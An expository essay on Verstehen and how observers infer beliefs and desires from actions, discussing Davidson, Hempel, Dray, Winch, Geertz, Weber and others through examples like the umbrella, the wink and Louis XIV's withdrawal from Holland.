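# Verstehen and the inference of beliefs from behaviour

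## What it means to explain an action by a belief

Verstehen, German for "understanding", is the term philosophers and social scientists use for grasping an action through the meaning it has for the agent, whoever performs it. Johann Gustav Droysen contrasted it in the nineteenth century with the explanation (*Erklären*) that natural scientists aim at, and Max Weber later brought it into sociology. Much of what an action means to an agent depends on the agent's beliefs, which observers cannot see and have to infer from the agent's movements and words.

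If a woman picks up an umbrella on her way out of the house, most people would explain this by saying that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. They may well be right, but she might instead think rain unlikely and hate getting wet so much that a small chance of it is enough. Or she might have no view about the weather and want to return the umbrella to the friend who lent it. Someone watching her leave would see the same thing in all three cases.

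The same belief can also lead to different actions. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and minds getting wet. Even then, she leaves it behind if she is too distracted to connect the rain with her wish to stay dry. Her action depends on belief, desire and reasoning together, so an observer who tests a guess about one of them against her behaviour is always testing assumptions about the other two as well.

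A belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), is roughly the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be the case. She need not be thinking about it at the time or feel strongly about it. Nearly everyone believes that they have a head, for example, though hardly anyone thinks about it. A desire is a state of wanting something. If the woman believes that it will rain and it stays dry, she has made a mistake, whereas merely wanting rain would leave her disappointed but not mistaken. An attribution is an observer's claim that an agent has a certain belief or desire, and it can be false.

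In a 1963 essay collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson set out how belief and desire combine. He held that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this attitude and belief together the primary reason. "Pro attitude" is a deliberately broad term that covers wants, urges, moral principles, a sense of duty, and even a lifelong yen, which the agent never thinks worth satisfying, to drink a can of paint. "Desire" will have the same breadth below.

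Two features of this account matter to anyone trying to infer beliefs. First, people seldom mention both the belief and the desire that explain an action. If a sailor explains that he is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing, the listener assumes, without noticing, that he wants to stop it from backing. That is harmless in conversation, but in an inference from action to belief the unstated part is an assumption that may be wrong. Second, a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. An observer who notices only the fleeing prowler, and asks what the man believed about prowlers, has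 started from the wrong description.

Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, described the dependence more abstractly, treating beliefs as functions from desires to behaviour and desires as functions from beliefs to behaviour. For example, someone who believes it will rain will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but go without one if they want to get soaked. An observer who sees only the behaviour is like someone trying to solve one equation with two unknowns, the belief and the desire. The observer also has to guess the form of the equation, which stands for how the agent reasons.

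### Why no set of behaviours defines a belief

Some mid-twentieth-century philosophers hoped to avoid this predicament by denying that there was anything hidden to infer. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism calls analytical behaviourism, to attribute a belief to someone is to describe what she might do in various situations, not to describe an inner state. Readers usually credit the doctrine to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), though the encyclopedia's *Gilbert Ryle* says only that he "is thought to have argued" for it. If the behaviourists had been right, each belief would have had its own list of behaviours, and an observer could have checked for them.

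Ryle's example was a gardener who expects rain and so leaves the watering-can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Place, who is largely sympathetic to Ryle, recounts Peter Geach's 1957 reply that the list describes the gardener only if he wants the garden to thrive. A disgruntled servant who wants it ruined may expect rain just as firmly and do none of these things. Geach added the case of Dr Johnson, who did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter and may have begun by standing bareheaded until a threatened shower fell. Nobody could recognise that as the behaviour of a man expecting rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

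A defender of the lists can try to patch them, but each patch brings back a word of the sort the definition was supposed to eliminate. Chisholm showed this in *Perceiving* with simple expectation, the case he thought most favourable to the behaviourist. Suppose that to expect an event is to be in a bodily state which the event would fulfil, or which its failure to happen would disrupt, where "fulfil" and "disrupt" stand for something a physiologist might measure, such as reinforcement or shock. Now suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, no fulfilment occurs, so the definition needs a clause saying that he perceives her to be his aunt. He might also meet her at the station while believing it to be the bus terminal, and be astonished to find her there, so the definition needs another clause about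 where he believes he is. If he is not much concerned about his aunt, he may feel nothing either way, so the behaviourist has to add that he is looking for her and that no stronger desire distracts him.

Davidson ran the same exercise on the belief that there is life on Mars. A man who makes the sound "Yes" on hearing "Is there life on Mars?" shows that he believes it only if he understands English, makes the sound intentionally, means it as an answer, and so on. Davidson saw "system in the failures" to find the right list of conditions, because beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only by way of further beliefs, desires and "attendings, without limit". Some beliefs also hardly show in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges morally wrong and has every reason to keep quiet.

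Actions depend jointly on beliefs and desires, but Place was right that this does not disprove that beliefs and desires are dispositions. He pointed out that physicists accept the same situation with electrical resistance. By Ohm's law, the current through a wire depends on both the voltage across it and its resistance, so neither alone is enough to predict the current, yet nobody concludes that resistance does not exist. His example also illustrates the difficulty of inferring beliefs from behaviour. A reading of two amperes fits ten volts across five ohms, and it also fits twenty volts across ten ohms. An electrician can tell which is correct by measuring the voltage separately. It is far from obvious that anyone can do the same for desire, because the usual substitute is to ask the agent, and her answer is another action, whose truthfulness depends on her wanting to tell the truth.

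The charge of circularity has an answer as well. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, sets out a technique that David Lewis applied to mental states in 1972, which is to define several states at once by their place in a pattern of causes. Schlosser's worked example is pain. For the umbrella, a toy version would run as follows. Let *R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) abbreviate the claim that dark clouds and gloomy forecasts tend to cause *x*₁, that past soakings tend to cause *x*₂, and that *x*₁ and *x*₂ together tend to cause umbrella-taking. Then:

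*S* believes that it will rain if and only if ∃*x*₁∃*x*₂ (*R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) and *S* is in *x*₁).

In words, there are two states that stand in this pattern, and *S* is in the one that clouds and forecasts tend to cause. The right-hand side contains no mental vocabulary, so the definition is no longer circular. Philosophers generally offer the technique in support of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use it too, provided they allow talk of the inner states that underlie dispositions to behave, though many of them would have thought this a large concession. Beliefs cannot be defined one at a time, each by its own behaviour, so the technique defines belief and desire together. It therefore changes little for an observer, who still cannot infer *x*₁ from seeing *S* with an umbrella once.

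### Cause, intelligibility and evidence

Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, regards a different objection as the most telling. People say that Brad behaves jealously because he feels jealous. If his jealousy simply is his tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause the behaviour, since nothing causes itself. The objection assumes that explaining someone's conduct by a state of mind means naming a cause. But an explanation might instead tell us what makes the woman's taking the umbrella intelligible, or what entitles an observer to say that she believed it would rain. These are easy to confuse with the question of what caused her to take it, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

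An act is intelligible once an observer can see what counted in its favour from the agent's point of view, and a suitable belief and desire are enough to show this. But suppose the woman believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry, and also knows that her friend wants the umbrella back. Either pair makes sense of what she does, yet she may have acted only because of her friend and would otherwise have risked the rain. Davidson insisted that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not perform it for that reason. He argued that the difference lies in whether the reason caused the action. Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him the main credit for overturning that consensus.

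A belief can explain an action without justifying it. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. She has not, and nothing justifies the murder, but his belief still explains what he did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* observes. A false belief can explain an action as well as a true one. An observer may therefore be justified in attributing the belief to Othello even though Othello was not justified in acting on it.

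Bennett considered what would justify attributing beliefs to animals, which cannot tell us what they believe. Suppose an animal reliably avoids leopards. One observer says that whenever it registers a threat from a leopard, it does something suited to escaping. A sceptic says that whenever a certain chemical reaches its nose, it makes a certain movement of the legs. If the sceptic's rule covers every case, Bennett thinks we should drop the richer description, because the simpler one already explains the behaviour. To decide between them, observers must find or arrange cases in which the two rules predict different behaviour, such as when the animal gets evidence of a leopard without the smell, or can escape only by some other movement. If it still gets away, perhaps after some trials to learn from, the observers are justified in describing it in terms of information and goals.

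The same test applies to the umbrella. If the woman takes it every grey morning out of habit, the sight of a grey sky explains her action as well as a belief about rain would. It would be more informative to watch her when the sky is blue but the radio forecasts a downpour, or when the umbrella is broken and she has only a raincoat. Such variations can show that she is responding to the prospect of rain, but not how likely she thinks rain is or how much she would mind it.

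### What an observer might get wrong

Often several attributions fit because the evidence so far is too thin to decide between them. This is underdetermination. One of the attributions may still be correct, so the observer should look for more evidence. The woman either has the rain in mind or does not, and an observer who follows her may see her hand the umbrella to a friend. Indeterminacy is the much stronger claim that even all possible evidence would fit several attributions, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Davidson and Daniel Dennett accept indeterminacy in at least some cases. Their arguments depend on a particular theory of what beliefs are, and nothing in the umbrella example supports so strong a conclusion.

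"Reliable" is also ambiguous. Someone who says that a method reliably infers beliefs from actions may mean that its attributions predict what the agent will do next, that they match what the agent reports when asked, or that the agent really holds the beliefs attributed to her. The case of the silent Muscovite shows that an attribution can meet some of these standards and fail others. A neighbour who takes him for a loyal supporter of the purges will correctly predict that he applauds at meetings, and he will confirm the attribution if she asks him, but she is wrong about what he believes. His brother, who knows his real opinion, might wrongly predict a protest because he has underestimated how frightened the man is. Prediction is often enough in ordinary life, but a jury deciding whether the defendant believed the gun was loaded needs to know what he actually believed.

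"Interpretivism" has two meanings. In the philosophy of mind, it is the view, which some writers call "interpretationism", that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. In the social sciences, it is a school of research, descended in part from Weber, whose members study the meanings that people attach to their own actions and institutions. Members of the school share an approach to studying people, not a thesis about what beliefs are, so an anthropologist can belong to it and think the philosophical view false. Here "interpretivism" means the philosophical view.

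An observer can infer an agent's beliefs from her actions in four main ways. The first is to re-enact her situation by imagining having her circumstances and attitudes and thinking the matter through as she would. Empathy in the broad sense distinguished in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* extends to beliefs in this way as well as to feelings. The second is to interpret her under a norm of rationality, looking for the beliefs and desires that make the most sense overall of what she says and does, usually on the presumption that most of her beliefs are true. The third, used by economists and decision theorists, is to offer her bets or other options and calculate from the preferences shown by her choices how confident she is and how much she values each outcome. The fourth is to model how an agent turns beliefs and goals into actions, then work backwards from the actions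 to the beliefs and goals most likely to have produced them.

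## Why beliefs are thought to explain actions, and the rival appeal to shared meanings

All four methods assume that beliefs help to explain what people do. If they do not, an observer who infers a belief from an action is looking for something that played no part in it. Circumstances alone often seem to explain an action, as when someone says that the woman took her umbrella because it was raining, but they cannot do so when the agent is mistaken about them. In the summer of 1688 Louis XIV withdrew military pressure from Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan, in a passage that the philosopher William Dray used as an example, explained this partly by Louis's expectation that a landing would bring England civil war and long troubles, while he conquered Europe at leisure. The English settled the matter far more quickly. Louis's belief that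 a long civil war was coming can still help to explain his decision, though the war itself cannot, because it never took place.

Even when the agent is right, the facts seem to explain her action only through her beliefs. Davidson pointed out that if one man steps on another's toes, this does not explain why the second man steps on the first man's toes unless the second believes that his own were stepped on. Similarly, "because it was raining" explains why the woman carried an umbrella only because the listener assumes that she had noticed the rain.

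Beliefs also allow an observer to predict a great deal from a few premises. Suppose he concludes that the woman believes it will rain. If she wants her washing dry, he can expect her to bring it in, and if she has invited friends to a picnic, he can expect her to telephone them, even if he has never seen her do either. He can combine each new desire he learns about with the beliefs he already knows of, so ten beliefs and ten desires give him up to a hundred pairs. Many of these pairs will predict nothing, and he may be wrong about the desires. Still, a record of her past behaviour alone would not help him predict what she will do about her first picnic.

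### Laws and good reasons

Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, held that explanations of this kind have the same logical form as explanations in physics. He had argued since 1942 that historians, like scientists, can explain an event only with the help of general laws that connect it with what went before. Philosophers call this the covering-law model. Applied to an action, it gives the following argument:

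1. *A* was in a situation of type *C*.
2. *A* was a rational agent.
3. In a situation of type *C*, any rational agent will do *x*.
4. Therefore, *A* did *x*.

The "situation" has to include the agent's aims, her beliefs about her circumstances and the means open to her, and any moral or other norms she accepts. Her beliefs need not be true or even well supported. Quentin Gibson gave the example of a man who walks round a ladder because he believes, without evidence, that walking under it would bring him bad luck. Gibson thought the man plainly irrational. Hempel replied that the man may be acting quite reasonably given what he believes, and that to explain his detour we need to know what he believes but not his grounds for it.

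By a "rational agent" Hempel meant someone with a set of tendencies to behave in certain ways, much as a magnetic bar has tendencies to attract and repel. The second premise then describes the agent's psychology without praising the agent, and the third is an empirical generalisation. An earlier version of the third premise, which *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) reproduces, is only that a rational agent will "probably" do *x*. This is easier to believe, but the premises then make the action likely rather than certain.

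Hempel wrote out the argument in answer to Dray, who had claimed in 1957 that historians usually explain an action differently, by reconstructing the calculation that would have led the agent to it, given his aims and his beliefs, mistaken or not. The agent need not have gone through this calculation consciously. Louis's withdrawal makes sense once we see that it would have been the thing to do if England really had been about to fall into serious internal conflict. In place of Hempel's second and third premises, Dray therefore had a single "principle of action": in a situation of type *C*, the thing to do is *x*. This principle is a standard of conduct, not a law. If other kings in Louis's position had kept up the pressure on Holland, their actions would have refuted a law that kings in that position withdraw, but not the principle that withdrawing was the sensible course. Dray granted,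 though, that very many exceptions would cast doubt on the principle.

Hempel objected, first, that there is often no such thing as *the* thing to do. Suppose someone may draw one metal ball from either of two urns and keep it. One urn holds platinum balls, worth 1,000 to her, and lead balls, worth 1. The other holds gold balls, worth 100, and silver balls, worth 10. She doesn't know the proportions in either urn. If she wants to make the worst outcome as good as possible, she should draw from the second urn, where she can do no worse than silver. If she wants a chance at the best outcome, she should draw from the first. Both policies have defenders, and she could follow either without being mistaken about what the balls are worth to her. But the example also raises a problem for Hempel's own third premise, which requires that there be something any rational agent would do. He proposed starting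 with simple cases in which a precise criterion of rationality is available.

Hempel's other objection is more serious. If Louis was in a certain situation and withdrawing was appropriate in it, it follows only that withdrawing would have been rational. People often fail to do what is rational, so this gives no grounds for believing that he withdrew. Hempel argued that to explain why he did, we must also assume that Louis was disposed at the time to do what was rational, and supply a generalisation about how people with that disposition behave. A proof that withdrawal was good strategy will hardly reassure anyone who doubts Trevelyan's explanation, because the explanation depends on whether Louis thought it was.

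This is a good argument against Dray's two premises, but Dray had asked for more than they contain. He wanted to know what considerations "convinced" the agent, and a consideration that convinced Louis did more than make his decision appropriate. The principle of action leaves this extra element unspecified. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, a discussion of Dray's book, argues that his fear of letting covering laws back into history hindered his more fruitful ideas, and this omission looks like an example.

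Hempel's extra premise, that the agent was rational, may be impossible to disprove. He acknowledged that when we work out someone's goals from her actions and beliefs, we normally assume that she will do what she believes offers the best chance of success. If so, any apparent lapse from rationality would only show that we had mistaken her beliefs or her goals. Hempel answered that we sometimes stand by our account of her beliefs and goals and conclude that she did not act rationally. She may overlook something she knows, forget part of what she wants or make a slip in her reasoning, especially if she is tired or in a hurry.

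Davidson objected that people who are irrational in Hempel's sense still act for reasons ("the looniest action has its reason"), so a general trait of rationality cannot be a premise in every explanation by reasons. A weaker premise, that the agent was rational with respect to this belief and this desire at this moment, seems to mean little more than that she would act on them, and Davidson doubted that anyone could test it separately.

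### Two reasons and one action

Davidson agreed with Hempel that the appropriateness of an action does not explain why someone performed it. *One Fell Swoop* (Sandis 2015) traces Davidson's 1963 argument back to this point. But Davidson thought the missing element was a cause, and that we can know an action's cause without knowing any law about actions of that kind.

Suppose a man who is poisoning Charles wants to spare him pain and also wants him out of the way. He may be acting on only one of these desires, and he may even be wrong about which, since one is much more pleasant to admit. Davidson argues that the man acts on the desire that, together with a related belief, causes him to administer the poison, and that this is what we mean when we say he did it *because* he wanted to spare Charles pain. The man's beliefs and desires can't by themselves show which he acted on, because he has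 both pairs and both fit the action.

The example shows that there is a difference to explain, but it does not strictly prove that the difference is causal. Davidson rested his case partly on the lack of any satisfactory alternative. Sandis thinks Davidson dismissed his opponents far too quickly, but accepts that they have to say what else the difference could be. Some of them appealed to the agent's own part in choosing which reason to act on, which is not much help without an account of what it is to act on one reason when one has two.

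Those opponents also argued that reasons could not be causes. One argument was that causes are events, whereas beliefs and desires are states. Davidson replied that a bridge may collapse because of a structural defect, which is a state, and that there is often a suitable event as well, such as a driver's noticing that his turn is coming up. Another argument, from A. I. Melden, was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. Wanting to turn on the light does not seem logically distinct from turning it on, since we have to mention the second to describe the first. But logical connections depend on how we describe things. If *A* caused *B*, we can call *A* "the cause of *B*". The sentence "the cause of *B* caused *B*" is then true by logic alone, but *A* still caused *B*.

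A remaining objection was that causes require laws and no reliable laws lead from reasons to actions. Davidson accepted both claims but denied that they prevent reasons from being causes. Someone who sees a rock go through a window knows that the rock broke it, even if she knows no law for predicting which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may use different terms. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, and nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. The laws behind our actions may likewise be neurological or chemical. So an observer can be right, and have good grounds for thinking, that a belief explains an action without knowing any law of behaviour.

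Davidson later gave a further reason for thinking that causes matter more here than generalisations. Ada presses the seven, the two, the nine and the cube root buttons on her calculator because she wants the cube root of 729 and believes this will give it to her. People do only a tiny fraction of the things they have some reason to do. Davidson's example is that far fewer people commit adultery than want to. So if Ada's desire is just a tendency to do whatever she thinks will satisfy it, the tendency is weak. Citing it alone would explain her action about as well as we explain a coin landing heads four times running by saying that this happens now and then. Yet her desire and belief explain her action very well, and Davidson thought this was because citing them identifies what caused it on this occasion.

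According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, the causal view is now so dominant that philosophers often regard it as obvious. This view makes the observer's task harder, because he has to find out which of the agent's beliefs and desires moved her, not only which she had. The natural check is to ask what the agent would have done without one of them, for example whether a man would have poisoned Charles if the painkillers had worked. Even this can mislead, because each of the man's motives might have been enough on its own.

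### Deviant causal chains

A belief and a desire can cause what they would justify without the person acting intentionally. In another of Davidson's examples, a climber is holding a second man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. His belief and desire would make sense of his letting go, and they caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

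Some causal chains deviate outside the agent. In an example of Daniel Bennett's that Davidson discusses, a gunman's shot misses but frightens some wild pigs, which trample the man he meant to kill. David Armstrong suggested that in an intentional killing, events must at least roughly follow the killer's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned about a bullet, not pigs, so by this condition the killing was not intentional. The condition does not exclude the climber's case. He thought that if his grip loosened he would be free of the other man, and events followed that reasoning, but the deviation came earlier, between his thought and the movement of his hands.

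Requiring that the belief and desire first cause the climber to want to loosen his hold doesn't help, because this new desire might be what unnerves him. Saying that they must cause the movement "in the right way" only names the problem. A common proposal since then is that the agent's attitudes must go on guiding the movement, so that he would have adjusted his grip if the rope had caught. This seems promising, since the unnerved climber has lost control of his hands. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way. He took causation to be necessary for acting on a reason, and never claimed to have said what would be sufficient.

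Someone watching from below might correctly conclude that the climber knew what would happen if he let go and that he wanted to be free of the other man. The observer would be right about the climber's beliefs and desires but still wrong to call it murder.

### Rules, shared meanings and the wink

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the agent did and wants to know why. Philosophers and social scientists influenced by Wittgenstein doubted that it was so easy to know what the agent did. Suppose a man at a meeting raises his arm. Before we ask which of his beliefs explains this, we have to know that he voted against the motion, and whether he did so depends on much more than the man and his arm. Peter Winch, as Sandis explains his view, held that to act on a reason is to follow a rule of some kind. To understand people in another society, we have to learn the norms that give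 their actions a point, as we would have to learn chess before we could follow a game, but we do not have to share their beliefs.

Charles Taylor extended this argument in 1971, claiming that people can vote only where they already distinguish a free choice from a forced one and treat certain movements as making such a choice. He called these meanings intersubjective because they belong to a practice that voters share, even when they disagree about almost everything, including whether voting is worth the trouble. A survey could not recover these meanings by adding up individual opinions. If Taylor was right, an observer who starts from individual beliefs has the order of explanation backwards, because nobody can believe that he is casting a vote unless the practice of voting exists.

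Clifford Geertz took the best-known example from Gilbert Ryle and put it at the centre of anthropology in 1973. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, while the other is winking at a friend. A third boy might parody the wink, and might practise at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time. Ryle called a description of the movement alone "thin" and one that includes its meaning "thick". For Geertz, a wink is possible only because there is a public code in which contracting an eyelid on purpose counts as a conspiratorial signal. An anthropologist who learns the code is therefore learning something the people she studies share, rather than guessing at their private thoughts.

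Geertz also told a story about observers who did not know the code. In Morocco in 1912, raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen. By local custom, a trader who had a pact with a sheikh could demand several times the value of what he had lost. Cohen set out with the sheikh's men and seized a flock belonging to the robbers' tribe, whose members recognised the claim, bargained with him and let him leave with five hundred sheep. The French soldiers who had recently arrived in the area could not make sense of this, so they decided that he was spying for rebel Berbers, imprisoned him and took the sheep. They could see what he had brought back, but because they did not know the custom, they attributed to him aims that he did not have.

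Sometimes a practice seems to explain an action with hardly any reference to people's private beliefs. When a judge enters a courtroom, everyone stands, and most visitors would want no more explanation than "that is what people do when the judge comes in". One person may revere the law, another may fear a fine, and a third may have been daydreaming and be copying her neighbours.

But now suppose one defendant stays in his seat. He knows the custom as well as anyone, and his sitting counts as defiance because of it. But the custom does not explain why he sat while the others stood, since it applied to all of them. To explain that, we need to know something about him, perhaps that he believes the court has no authority over him and wants to make this plain.

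The problem of the two reasons comes up again within the practice. Melden described a driver who is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows that one signals by raising an arm, and raises his arm. Melden suggested that, given all this, the driver is signalling. Davidson replied that we still do not know why he raised his arm. He had a reason to signal, but he may have been waving to a friend.

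A rule's effect on what people do also depends on what they believe about it. Imagine an auction where regular customers bid by scratching their noses. A visitor who doesn't know this scratches his nose, and the auctioneer takes it for a bid. The regular beside him makes the same movement under the same rule, but she does it because she believes that this is how to bid, whereas he had an itch. A second visitor wrongly thinks that scratching one's nose means dropping out. When he scratches his, the actual rule cannot explain it, any more than an actual English civil war can explain what Louis did. We have to say what he took the rule to be. Beliefs about the rule are not always enough, as the wink shows. The boy with the twitch may know the code as well as his friend does, and the difference is that his friend meant to signal and he did not.

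Sandis thinks philosophers lost something valuable when they forgot Winch, but he concedes that Winch's approach faces a serious objection: a reason can make an action intelligible without being the reason the agent acted. A follower of Winch could reply that he was asking what people are doing, not why one person did it and another didn't. That seems fair, but it means the two sides are answering different questions and no longer compete. Davidson himself accepted that when we learn someone meant her action as a lie, an insult or a knight's gambit, we see its point in a setting of rules and conventions.

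Shared meanings are therefore the background to explanations by belief, not a replacement for them. They determine what a movement can count as, and so which beliefs and intentions an observer should consider. They also limit what he can infer, because the more firmly a custom governs an action, the more people conform whatever their beliefs, and the less the action reveals about any one of them. If everyone in a courtroom stands, an observer can conclude little more than that most of them knew when to stand, whereas a defendant who stays seated gives much better evidence of what he thinks.

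### The eliminativist challenge

Some philosophers have denied that anyone has beliefs. Paul Churchland came to this view after trying to state the law that Hempel's model needs. The law was roughly that if someone wants an outcome, believes that doing *x* is the best way to bring it about, has no overriding want, and knows how to do *x* and is able to, then she does *x*. Davidson objected that she may fail to put the want and the belief together. By 1981 Churchland had concluded that folk psychology, the everyday theory in which "belief" and "desire" occur, is radically false, and that neuroscientists would discard it as chemists had discarded phlogiston. He complained that it had hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, that it left sleep, mental illness and much of learning unexplained, and that it did not fit with the rest of science.

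In 1983, Stephen Stich described Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss who, when asked, still said that President McKinley had been assassinated. She could not say what an assassination was, or whether McKinley was dead. It is hard to tell whether she believed he had been assassinated, and Stich thought a science of the mind should not depend on such questions.

People use folk psychology mainly to work out who will turn up where, and why, and it succeeds too often for luck to be a likely explanation. It may be a poor theory of sleep, but people seldom use it for that purpose. Mrs T shows that belief has borderline cases, as baldness does, but these don't cast doubt on the clear ones. Beliefs could also exist even if much of what people say about them were false. Ancient astronomers were right that stars exist, though they were wrong about nearly everything else to do with them.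 Stich later gave up his argument against the existence of beliefs, partly for this reason.

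## How empathic re-enactment is supposed to reach another's beliefs

If beliefs help to explain actions, an observer needs a way to find out which beliefs an agent had. One old suggestion is that he should imagine her situation and think it through as she would. Most people do something like this when they wonder why a friend is late. The thinkers who made a method of it disagreed about what the observer has to imagine. Their disagreement matters because he may have to assume the very beliefs he is trying to discover.

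### Understanding is not the same as empathy

Droysen wrote that historians want to understand rather than explain. By explaining, he meant deriving an event as the conclusion of an argument. The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey followed him, holding that "we explain nature, but understand the life of the soul". Later writers often took Dilthey to mean that historians understand people through empathy. Martindale, in *Verstehen*, for example, says Dilthey held that we grasp other people's meanings empathically and that full understanding requires reliving their experience.

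This account makes empathy far too central. Makkreel (1996), in *How is empathy related to understanding?*, points out that *Einfühlung* (empathy) seldom occurs in Dilthey's writings, and warns against reducing his *Verstehen* to it. Dilthey's interpreter starts from what people have expressed in words, works and deeds, and moves back and forth between part and whole, for example between a sentence and the letter it appears in, or between the letter and its writer's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Droysen and other nineteenth-century writers on interpretation expected the interpreter to check her sources and study how people used words at the time, as well as use her imagination. If a historian reads a letter in which one king calls another "my brother" and merely imagines writing it herself, she will misjudge his feelings, because monarchs addressed each other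 that way as a matter of form.

*Verstehen* is an aim, and empathy is one possible means to it. These writers also asked what justifies an interpretation, which is a different question from what mental process produces it.

### Lipps and the inference by analogy

Theodor Lipps did put empathy at the centre. He took the idea from aesthetics, where he had used it to explain why a sunset looks beautiful, and turned it into an account of how we know that other people have minds. The standard account at the time was the inference by analogy, which philosophers associate with John Stuart Mill. Suppose an observer sees a man clutching his jaw and groaning. He reasons as follows:

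1. The man is clutching his jaw and groaning.
2. When I do that, pain causes it.
3. The man is like me, so similar behaviour in him has a similar mental cause.
4. Therefore, pain is causing his behaviour.

An obvious objection is that the observer generalises from a single case, his own. Lipps objected instead that the third step assumes the observer can already think of someone else as having a mind. If the observer knows what pain is only from feeling it, he has no concept of a pain he does not feel, and more evidence will not give him that concept.

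Lipps proposed instead that we instinctively imitate the expressions we see, usually without any outward movement. When an observer looks at an angry woman, he inwardly begins to imitate her expression, and this arouses something like anger in him. Because he is attending to her and does not notice his imitation, he sees the anger in her face.

This probably does not escape Lipps's own objection. The anger the observer feels is still his own, and he still has to attribute it to the other person. According to *Direct perception and simulation*, Lipps even accepted that what we know of other people is our own experience projected onto them. His account is also harder to apply to beliefs, because a belief such as that it will rain has no typical facial expression, as anger does. Lipps thought we also recognise intellectual activity through inner imitation, but an observer can copy a frown of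 concentration without learning what the other person is thinking about.

The phenomenologists, philosophers who tried to describe experience as we have it, accepted his criticism of the inference by analogy but not his alternative. Max Scheler held that we normally perceive someone's anger or shame directly in her face, gestures or tone of voice, rather than seeing bodily movements and working out what lies behind them. Edith Stein and Edmund Husserl likewise treated empathy as a distinct kind of experience that involves no inference. Dan Zahavi, who defends a similar view today, has described empathy as giving more or less direct access to beliefs as well as to feelings and desires.

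This is persuasive for emotions and simple goals, but much less so for beliefs. Anyone can see that the woman in the hall is picking up an umbrella on purpose, and perhaps that she is in a hurry, but she looks the same whether she expects rain or is returning the umbrella to a friend. *Direct perception and simulation* suggests that the two sides in the current debate are partly arguing about different things. Zahavi uses "empathy" for our basic awareness of what other people are going through. Frédérique de Vignemont and Pierre Jacob, who defend an account closer to Lipps's, reserve the word for imaginatively sharing a feeling that one already knows the other person has, so on their definition nobody can empathise with a belief.

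### Weber's woodcutter

In *Definition of Sociology*, Weber says that we understand some things just by looking, as when we see that a man is chopping wood or that someone is reaching for a doorknob to shut the door. He calls this direct observational understanding. Explanatory understanding also requires the motive. The woodcutter may be working for a wage, gathering fuel for himself, enjoying the exercise or working off a fit of rage, and to understand why he is chopping, we have to place the act in one of these contexts. His beliefs vary with the motive. If he is working for a wage, he presumably believes that someone will pay him, whereas a man working off his rage need not have any view about what happens to the wood.

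Weber held that imagining oneself in an agent's place greatly helps in understanding them but is not necessary, since "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". He thought we understand people best when they choose suitable means to an end in light of the facts, and fairly well when they make mistakes we are liable to make ourselves. Ultimate values very different from our own are much harder to understand, and sometimes we can only accept them as given. If he is right, an observer can hope to re-enact a stranger's beliefs about how to get what she wants, but may have to learn what she wants in some other way.

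Weber insisted that an interpretation, however much sense it makes, remains only "a peculiarly plausible hypothesis" about what caused the action. People hide their motives even from themselves, similar actions can have opposite motives, and when motives conflict we often cannot tell which was stronger. He therefore distinguished two standards. An interpretation is adequate on the level of meaning if its parts fit together in a way we recognise as typical. It is causally adequate if experience shows that events of this kind probably follow one another in this way. For example, the correct answer to a sum is adequate on the level of meaning, but we need statistics to know how often people actually write it down.

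Gresham's Law meets both standards. When two coins have the same legal value but one contains more valuable metal, people keep that one and spend the other. Their motive is easy to understand, but Weber regarded the law as established because there was evidence that the undervalued coins really had disappeared from circulation. Such evidence is seldom available for a single decision. An observer can look for cases that are alike except for the motive. Failing that, he can try what Weber called an "imaginary experiment", in which he works out what the agent would have done without the motive. This procedure is risky because the observer's imagination supplies both the interpretation and the test, and Weber himself called it dangerous and uncertain.

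### Collingwood and the emperor's edict

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood gave re-enactment a much larger role. In *The Idea of History*, he describes a historian reading an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman imperial laws. She can translate every word and still not know what it meant for an emperor to issue it. To know that, Collingwood argues, she has to see the situation as the emperor did, work out what could be done about it, and then weigh the reasons for each option, thereby repeating the deliberation that led to the edict.

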